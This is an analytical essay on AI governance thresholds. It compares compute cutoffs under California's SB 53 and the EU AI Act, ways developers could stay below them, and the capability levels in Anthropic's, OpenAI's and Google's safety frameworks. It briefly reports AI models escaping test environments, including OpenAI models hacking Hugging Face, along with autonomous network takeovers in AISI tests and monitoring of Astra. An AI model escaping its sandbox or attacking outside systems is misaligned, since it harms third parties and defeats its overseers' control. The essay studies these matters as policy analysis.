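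Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the disclosure is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most powerful models, having used more than 10^26 operations, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. If they did, the American cutoff still covers the most powerful models. It also still covers the company, because one model above the cutoff is enough to bring a developer under SB 53. But the duties to publish facts about a new model and to report critical incidents apply only to models above the cutoff. Anthropic could release a model below the cutoff that leads the field in some respect, and neither duty would apply to it.

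The EU's cutoff has been less prone to this kind of error, because Llama 3.1 405B is above it and recent Claude models may well be too.

Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Such errors make it hard for rivals to verify compliance. Had Anthropic promised its rivals to stay below 10^26, those estimates might have led them to conclude wrongly that it had broken its promise. A regulator can ask for the records, but a competitor has to rely on outside estimates or on what Anthropic chooses to publish. The same errors may have distorted the efficiency estimates. If outsiders overestimated the compute of recent models by more than that of older ones, efficiency has improved faster than they calculated.

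backslashN draws a gloomier conclusion, about international agreements. One proposal, known as Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the reasoning that inspectors would be monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. That reasoning fails once a cluster too small to monitor can train a dangerous model. Anthropic's figures do not show that this has happened, because a run just below 10^26 still needs thousands of chips for months. They do suggest that the margin is smaller than people outside the companies had assumed.

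California's legislators considered a partial answer in 2024. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) notes that a May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The later version replaced that test with a count of operations and a cost. The draft would have accounted for better methods, but a developer would have had to predict its model's benchmark scores to know whether the law applied.

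### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener thought Newsom should have accepted the stricter SB 1047. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

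An incident can fall outside SB 53 because the model used too little compute to count as a frontier model, or because the event did too little harm. For example, when a developer loses control of a model, the law counts it as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a break-in at a website normally would not. Only the first reason counts against the compute cutoff. The hack shows that the law missed an event its author wanted it to cover, but it is weaker evidence against the 10^26 cutoff, since a lower one would have made no difference if the definition of harm was what excluded the event.

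That November, California's review of its AI safety laws proposed changes that would reduce both problems. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the review recommended broader incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies, following dozens of incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If the state required every developer to report such escapes, nobody would need to establish a model's training compute to decide whether the public should be told.

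### Ability that the training total misses

Two models trained with the same total compute can differ widely in ability, partly because their developers divided it differently between pretraining and reinforcement learning. An operation spent on reinforcement learning does not necessarily add as much ability as one spent on pretraining. Reinforcement learning helps most with tasks that a computer can grade, such as mathematics and programming. A developer that moves compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning may therefore get a model that is much better at hacking for the same total compute.

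Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Progress on a benchmark from the research group METR, which measures how long the tasks that models can complete take people, sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a growing focus on reinforcement learning, though the timing doesn't establish the cause. If reinforcement learning was responsible, the relationship between compute and ability began to change only months after governments chose the original cutoffs, which relied on it.

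Distillation further weakens the link between compute and risk. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that learning from an existing model can cut the compute a new one needs by up to about tenfold. A model that would normally take 5 × 10^25 operations might then take 5 × 10^24, half the European cutoff. Since the Commission's guidelines don't count the original model's compute toward the new model's total, the new model falls below the cutoff even if the original is far above it. The original model's provider still has duties for that model, but a different company may make the new one, with weaker security and fewer staff to test it.

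A developer or user can also make up for less training by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos report that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on an answer typically makes up for about a hundredfold cut in training compute. Within limits, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26.

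Suppose an ordinary answer costs one cent and the improved answer costs $1 to $10. A company that serves a billion answers a day could not afford this, so it has good reason to train the larger model, but a criminal who needs one good answer can easily pay $10. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that in mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more computation per answer can reduce training computation by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. At the same starting price, such an answer would cost $1,000 to $10,000, which a hostile government might be willing to pay for a working cyberattack. They caution that the exact rates are uncertain because these figures come from experiments designed for other purposes.

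*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the limit on how much computation an AI agent may use changes how capable it appears, how difficult a task it can solve, and even how fast the frontier seems to be moving. Earlier AISI results, published in March 2026, suggested that modest limits understated what models could do in cyber tasks. A model therefore has no single level of ability for a training compute total to predict, because its ability depends on how much computation the user lets it use when running.

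In her July 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker concluded that compute thresholds, as governments were then using them, were shortsighted and likely to fail to reduce risk. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly. In a passage that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, she objected that many techniques greatly improve performance but are "completely ignored by compute thresholds" because they don't add to total training compute.

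Hooker's prediction that the relationship between compute and risk would keep changing has held up very well, and Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence for it. Her complaint that thresholds ignore some techniques is now only partly right, since California and the EU count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not the computation used to run models for users. It is too early to say whether the thresholds have failed to reduce risk. Kaplan's remark about the importance of compute also counts against any reading of Hooker in which compute hardly matters.

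### Ordinary models above the line

A fixed cutoff also covers more models every year, most of them further and further behind the best. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that between 45 and 148 will have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

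Kumar and Manning start with the total computation that the world devotes to AI. Past data on notable models suggested that this grows 6.3-fold a year, while a separate analysis of chip supply suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the second figure three times as much weight, which yields about 4.1-fold. They assumed that developers use 40% of the total to train models for public release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

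They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, and nearly all the rest went to models between ten and a hundred times smaller. The split was similar from 2017 to 2023, so they assumed it would continue. They also assumed that each year's largest run would use between 5% and 50% of that year's training compute. They then drew imaginary models at random within each size range until the compute for that range ran out, and counted how many were above each cutoff.

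The number rises because the cutoff is fixed. When Kumar and Manning counted only models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, the median forecast stayed at 14 to 16 new models a year. Falling prices partly explain why so many models outside that range will pass the fixed cutoff. If the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, the 10^25 run that Clark priced at about $10 million in 2024 will cost about $2.7 million in 2028, which many companies and some universities could afford.

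It is hard to tell whether the forecast is on track. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 in Epoch AI's database as of the end of 2024, and Kumar and Manning counted about 30 as of April 2025. If the number grows steadily from 30 to the median forecast, it will be about 63 in December 2026. Growth to the low and high ends of the range would put it at about 51 and 83. Outsiders cannot precisely check the number against these figures, because many developers no longer publish their training compute, and Anthropic's disclosure shows that estimates can be wrong in the same direction for a whole family of models. The disclosure also gives some reason to think that the forecast for 10^26 is too high, because the method assumes that developers keep putting their growing stock of chips into ever larger training runs.

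The database also undercounts models well behind the frontier, because it includes only notable ones, such as those that are widely cited, expensive or popular. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own projections, which will probably fall further below the true count as the cutoff falls further behind the best models. The number of models also differs from the number with European duties. Some Chinese models will never reach the European market, while companies that heavily modify other people's models may acquire duties of their own.

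Whether it is a mistake to include all these extra models depends on the cutoff's purpose. The AI Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, and by that definition a model hundreds of times smaller than the largest should not be above the cutoff. But better methods make each operation achieve more. Even at the threefold rate, 10^25 operations in 2028 would achieve what 2.4 × 10^27 would have achieved in 2023, over a hundred times GPT-4's total. If a certain level of skill in biology or hacking is dangerous regardless of what other models can do, many of the extra models are dangerous too, and the regulator is right to look at them. They would be harmless only if society's defenses had improved in the meantime.

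Kumar and Manning warn that a government that underestimates how many models its threshold will cover may fail to build the capacity to enforce its own rules. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time, and Heim and Koessler had recommended regular updates from the start. But changing the cutoff can't reduce both errors at once. Raising it would exclude more of the efficient models that already fall below it, and lowering it would increase the number of ordinary models it covers.

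### Staying under the line

Developers use efficient methods regardless of the law because these methods save money, and a compute cutoff gives them another reason. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argued in 2024 that the EU's threshold encourages providers to get their models under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

Pistillo and Villalobos identified four techniques that a developer could use this way and proposed a remedy for each. They wrote while Biden's order was still in force, and addressed each remedy to the US government, the EU or both.

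| Technique | How it could keep a model below the cutoff | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains a model to just below the line, then improves it in a later stage that may not count | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Reusing a model, including distillation | An existing model teaches the new one, which needs less training of its own | Allow for a saving of up to about ten times |
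| Model expansion | The developer enlarges a small trained model instead of starting again | Allow for a saving of 20% to 76% |
| Extra computation for each answer | The developer trains less and lets the model work longer in use | Take this computation into account |

The 15% figure comes from their finding that once fine-tuning uses 14.4% of the original training compute, it improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%. California and the Commission have since closed the fine-tuning gap, but the gaps for distillation and for extra computation when a model is used remain largely open.

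The remedies for reuse and expansion would make a compute cutoff harder to apply. An auditor can check how many operations a developer performed but can only estimate how many it saved, because the equivalent training run from scratch never happened. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^24 operations on an expanded model. If expansion saved 20%, the equivalent run would have taken about 6 × 10^24, below the European cutoff. If it saved 76%, the equivalent is about 2.1 × 10^25, twice the cutoff. The regulator would have to pick a figure between the two, and the developer could reasonably dispute it. A rule that adjusts for every such technique would track capability more closely, but companies would find it harder to predict whether a rival's model was above the cutoff.

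Economists have found clear evidence of firms avoiding a numerical threshold in France, where many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees. A firm of that size must set up a works council, for example, and share profits with its staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. It estimated that the laws cost affected firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. That was enough to keep many firms at 49, because employing one fewer person costs a firm little.

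A developer can also avoid the EU's presumption by cutting its training run slightly, from 1.05 × 10^25 operations to 0.95 × 10^25, with hardly any loss of capability. Small companies have the strongest reason to do this, since safety testing and cybersecurity could add noticeably to the cost of a run that takes a few million dollars. The incentive is weaker at the American cutoff, because writing reports adds very little to the cost of a run on the scale of 10^26 operations, and a company that also has a larger model must publish its safety framework anyway.

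Public data cannot yet show convincingly whether AI developers cluster below the cutoffs as French firms do below 50 employees. Garicano and colleagues had administrative records on a huge number of firms and an exact threshold. Kumar and Manning's database had compute estimates for about 450 models from 15 years of AI development, and outsiders made many of those estimates. Even the Commission accepts figures that are off by 30%, and errors that large would hide a cluster between 0.9 and 1.0 × 10^25. Anthropic's models are weak evidence of clustering because, although most are below 10^26, many are well below it, and firms that want to avoid a threshold stop just short of it.

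## Capability levels as common lines

The main problem with compute thresholds is that training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. A capability level is defined by the dangerous ability itself, so it still covers a model that reaches that ability with a tenth of the usual compute. But each company describes dangerous abilities in its own words, whereas 10^26 operations means the same thing to all of them.

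### The parts of a capability level

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes capability thresholds as points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. A complete capability level has four parts: a threat, the degree of ability that makes the threat serious, a test for that ability, and the safeguards the developer must apply once a model has it. In OpenAI's policy, for example, one threat is a biological attack by terrorists, which becomes serious when a model can give a novice meaningful help to create a known biological weapon. OpenAI tests models for this ability and must protect any model that has it against theft and misuse before releasing it.

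Two companies share a capability level only if all four parts match. If they used the same wording but different tests, they could disagree about whether a model had reached the level. Companies that used the same tests but required different safeguards would agree that the model had reached the level but still treat it differently.

### The current tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

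Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research. Google also sets an alert threshold for each level, so it can investigate before a model reaches that level. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but not severe.

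Anthropic originally used numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a list of required protections. It still calls the protections on its existing models ASL-3, but it no longer lists protections for higher levels because it found such lists "overly rigid". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead names four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its industry-wide recommendations are mostly that developers make a strong argument that the danger is contained, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally.

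### The same threat in three wordings

All three companies worry about AI helping people make biological weapons, but they define that help differently.

| Level | Who gets the help | What they can then do | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None given |
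| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, without a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
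| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or have the model make a regulated or new one from start to finish | None given |

The first three rows are roughly comparable, since each is about people of modest means or skill causing mass harm, but they can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model lets a biology graduate grow a known pathogen but doesn't help spread it. The model has reached OpenAI's High level, which requires only that a novice can create the threat. It has not clearly reached Anthropic's level, which also requires being able to deploy it. Google would have to estimate the expected harm, which depends on how likely the graduate is to work out how to spread the pathogen.

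The higher tiers are harder to match. OpenAI's second biology level covers a worse threat than its first, whereas Google's only additional level, introduced in April, covers a lesser one.

The definitions differ more for AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better methods together bring a ninefold improvement in a normal year, so a doubled pace would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). One version of OpenAI's Critical level requires that, for several months, a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If the baseline were also ninefold a year, a full year at that pace would bring about a 59,000-fold improvement (9^5). Google's lower research level requires progress to accelerate "substantially" and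 gives no figure.

These differences already make public statements hard to compare. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. An outsider cannot tell from these statements whether Anthropic's research had sped up more than Google's or whether Anthropic had set a lower threshold.

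### From one company's policy to law

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, with AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. At first, "ASL" could mean either a class of models or a set of protections, but Anthropic restricted it to protections in October 2024.

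Governments took up the idea at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish its approach before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The companies agreed on a format and a deadline, but not on where any threshold should be. METR later counted twelve companies with policies in this format, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

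The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, made the format more precise. Companies that sign its safety chapter must divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers based on capability, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, but each company decides what level of capability is unacceptable. Every signatory must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Google's framework now covers much the same areas. Three months before the code appeared, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework, saying in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle the risk through other policies.

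California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois require a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it defines and assesses the thresholds that show whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. This gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also a reason to define their thresholds vaguely, because a vague threshold is harder to violate. Anthropic deals with the legal definitions in separate compliance documents, so its best-known policy is not necessarily the one a court would enforce.

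### How Anthropic activated ASL-3

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It applied them because it could no longer show that the model was below the threshold for biological weapons, though it had not concluded that the model had reached it.

The decision followed from a change Anthropic had made the previous October. The company now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, rather than check whether it passed a fixed set of tests. In one trial of Opus 4, participants drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had been able to make its case for every earlier model, but results like this prevented it from doing so for Opus 4.

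The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the company to deploy a model if it was far enough below the thresholds for ordinary protections to be enough, or if Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections and confirmed through a further assessment that the model didn't need even stronger ones. Anthropic took the second route. It added classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers for help with weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, which would slow down anyone stealing the model. Anthropic ruled out the need for the next level and released the model the same day.

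Two companies with the same written threshold can add protections at different points if one acts when it cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold and the other waits for proof that it has. Suppose the danger threshold is a tripling of a novice's chance of success, and tests can measure this multiple to within 1 either way. The first company adds protections at a measured score of 2 and the second at 4, so a model that scores 2.5 gets protections only from the first. With less precise tests, the first company would act at a lower score and the second at a higher one.

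OpenAI soon used the cautious trigger too. In June 2025 it announced that its models were approaching its High level for biology, and in July it treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause biological harm. Two rivals had made the same kind of decision about the same threat within two months. This is the best evidence that capability levels can coordinate companies, but it is not strong, because their models were improving at a similar rate and each company was following its own policy.

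### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. The second is to invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards for such a model.

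On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for its unreleased model Astra. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's tool use.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail on 18 August. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It attributed the slowdown partly to the Hugging Face hack, in which Astra played no part. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the work it monitored. If staff who received one of the most serious alerts could not show within 30 minutes that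 it was false, they had to stop the activity.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in its *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the model's strongest cyber functions and acknowledged that this would also stop some agencies and businesses from using them to fix their own systems.

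The rating clearly changed what OpenAI did, somewhat to the company's disadvantage, but it is less clear whether OpenAI did everything its framework required. Some Astra training continued in August under the new controls. The framework allows this only if OpenAI had already specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. The framework left that standard to be defined later, so outsiders had no earlier text to check the new controls against.

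On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from independent tests of GPT-6 Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The tests used its hardest simulated company network, which was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models took over the network without help in every completed run, and both did original security research along the way. The newer model's takeovers had a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, never succeeded.

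The institute concluded that the results support the Critical rating for both models. The results fit the second definition, a new attack on a hardened target, reasonably well. They do not establish the first, which concerns many real critical systems, because the test used one simulated network. Nobody was defending that network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute also turned off the models' safeguards, which is the right way to measure ability but doesn't show what an ordinary user could do.

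A rival with an equally capable model would not necessarily have the same duties. Google has a single cyber level and recommends only moderately strong security for models that reach it, because it expects defenders to adapt and thinks tighter security would hold back innovation too much. Anthropic's four thresholds do not include cyberattacks, although the company restricted access to its own hacking-capable model, Mythos, in April. The Michael Dukakis Institute praised OpenAI's openness but objected that OpenAI alone sets and assesses its "Critical" threshold, and that outsiders cannot match it to another developer's. The institute wants a public registry of systems that have crossed significant thresholds.

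The British institute's test may work better as a common line than any company's definition, because "takes over this network unaided" means the same thing whichever company built the model, and one outside body can test them all. But the test would need replacing often. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network, and by December two models were taking over its hardest one every time.

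### Applying the four-part test

People who follow AI easily remember named tiers such as "ASL-3" and "Critical", and a company gets attention when it announces that a model has reached one. The companies share a list of threats, but each tier name belongs to one company, so none is the obvious choice for everyone, just as students split between Lincoln and Washington when both were on the list. The boundaries between tiers are not natural ones either. In 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define each new level in advance because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

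Compliance is much harder to observe. Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute, but they learned of all these crossings from the companies. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found Anthropic's announcement about AI research in an amendment to its prospectus. The day before that filing, Anthropic had reported, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since the filing was about expected progress and the report was about one model, but a competitor trying to decide whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold could easily have misread either.

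Even the company that built a model may not be sure whether it has reached a capability threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its research threshold as then defined, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic's current policy provides some outside scrutiny. If a risk report covers a model above the research threshold and leaves out important information, the company must show an almost complete version to an independent reviewer, who can publish criticisms.

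Anthropic and Google both show some sign of wanting to match their rivals. Google says its security recommendations are effective only if the entire field applies them. Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary to match its competitors' protections, provided it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can show that it has contained the risk. This is how a laboratory would behave in the stag hunt. But Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether this condition is met. Companies cannot easily see when their rivals cross a capability level or what safeguards they have, so they may fail to coordinate even when they all want to.

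A compute threshold can be moved to another power of ten, but there are few capability levels to fall back on. OpenAI has no level above Critical, which both versions of Astra have already reached, so a later model could be far better at hacking without crossing another line. Google's milder levels let it act earlier but don't add a line above the highest level.

### Precursor traits in a proposed ban

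A legislature could avoid some of these problems by setting the same line for every company. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with "precursor" traits listed in the bill.

Listing a trait helps make it a focal point because the list is one public text that applies to everyone, and because a ban on having the trait at all resembles Schelling's "no gas". But someone must still decide whether a particular system has the trait, which brings back the problem of testing, and mistakes would have worse consequences under a prohibition.

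The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. If so, companies would have to withdraw existing products, not just stop at their current capabilities, and each would have a strong reason to dispute what the traits mean. That month Casar called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. That ban would cover only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

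This is close to what Anthropic's research threshold is meant to capture, and the company's experience suggests that the wording would be difficult. Anthropic rewrote the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was no faster than before. If a statute didn't settle that case, each company could decide it for itself.

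## How capability levels weaken

Companies write their own capability levels, so they can settle an awkward case by rewriting the level. A level can also weaken while its wording stays the same, either because a clause releases the company from its commitments once a rival drops its precautions, or because tests can no longer show whether a model has reached the level.

### Rewriting the level

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions since the first edition in September 2023, seven of them from 2025 or 2026. OpenAI has revised its framework less often. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the April 2025 edition was the first to change the framework since it appeared in December 2023. The table compares the old and new wording for some of the main changes.

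| Change | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a model above "medium risk" | No release of a High model "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized" |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard exempts only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It exempts "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" |
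| Anthropic, February 2026 | A "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following" unilaterally |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | AI research threshold: "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | "doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities" |
| Google, April 2026 | A section headed "Misalignment (Exploratory Approach)" | A tracked level for "Stealth and Situational Awareness" |

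Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite changed the most. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had promised to hold back any dangerous model until the company's safeguards were good enough. Anthropic now says that this promise failed to account for what other developers would do. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise because of what it expected its rivals to do. In the game between two laboratories, a laboratory likewise stops holding back when it puts the chance that its rival will hold back below two-thirds.

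GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about these constraints than to retain promises it would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the original idea, says one aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards by having them state that a model was unsafe to train without them. Anthropic now relies on a published roadmap to create this pressure, but its goals are "not hard commitments", and missing one would be embarrassing without stopping a training run.

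Anthropic made a smaller change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied its ASL-3 security standard to a model. It expanded the list of insiders that the standard did not have to protect against. Anthropic argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee. That may well be right, but a rival would still have seen Anthropic relax the standard just before having to meet it.

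OpenAI's 2023 limit on releases applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas its new levels describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds them. This makes the change smaller than it looks in Fortune (2025), which reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing a high-risk one with suitable precautions. OpenAI also removed its two lower levels and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of areas for which it was still developing tests. It said that each of the two remaining levels now led to specific duties, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the new text did not yet specify what OpenAI would do at the Critical level. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complains that the framework covers only dangers that someone has already named and can measure.

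Google has mostly tightened its framework. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, said it sharpened its definitions in September 2025 to identify the threats that needed the strictest controls. That could have left milder threats without a level, but the April 2026 edition added levels for them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that Google also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. It did so less than a year after Anthropic had exempted sophisticated insiders. Both companies gave sensible reasons, but their changes moved them further from a common standard.

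### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

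Such a clause can make mutual restraint more stable, because it limits what a careful laboratory stands to lose. In the stag hunt, laboratory A gets 4 for holding back if B does too, but 0 if B races. Suppose A can switch to racing as soon as B does, and so get 2 instead of 0. If p is the probability that B holds back, A's expected payoff from starting with restraint rises from 4p to

4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p.

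Racing from the start is still worth 2 + p, so restraint is better whenever p is above zero. Without the clause, p had to be above two-thirds. If A notices late and gets only 1 after switching, restraint is worth 1 + 3p, which is better than racing only if p is above one-half.

When the payoff from racing alone is 5, the clause works as a threat to retaliate, which can deter B from racing in repeated play as long as B knows about it.

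With more laboratories, the same clause can spread one company's decision to all the others. Suppose six laboratories each have a 5% chance of abandoning restraint each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. If one defection releases the rest, all six race in 26% of years, which raises the average number racing from 0.3 to 1.6. A false report of a defection has the same effect as a real one, so OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts first matters.

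OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's prevents the two companies from undercutting each other indefinitely, but it still lets OpenAI match most of the rival's first cut. If a rival cut its safeguards from 8 to 3 on a hypothetical ten-point scale, OpenAI could lower its own to just above 3. The condition that overall risk must not rise much also gives limited protection, because once a dangerous system is widely available, a second one may add little risk, and every other company can make the same argument.

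Anthropic starts from the opposite presumption. Under its current policy, it will delay a model above its research threshold as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model. The delay can end when Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that its competitors have contained the risk, it will contain the risk as well as they have. But if rivals are close behind and their precautions are unclear, which is quite likely, Anthropic does not promise to delay, although it says it might still pause.

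If two companies lacked information about each other, both would keep their safeguards under OpenAI's clause, but both would be free to continue under Anthropic's clauses. Anthropic's version more accurately reflects what a company will do under competitive pressure, but it depends on evidence that companies seldom have.

When Anthropic justifies a decision largely on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also says that in such cases it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. These checks make a retreat more visible, but they don't give rivals a reason to stop.

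Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival has introduced, if it can do so at similar or lower cost. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the strategy of influencing rivals by example a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's top is "still woefully inadequate" and that its race for capability encourages others to race. Companies that match each other's safeguards can converge on a standard that is too low.

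### Tests that cannot find the limit

A test can show that a model is below a capability level only if the model fails the test. Once a model passes the hardest tasks available, testers know that it is at least that capable, but not how much more it can do.

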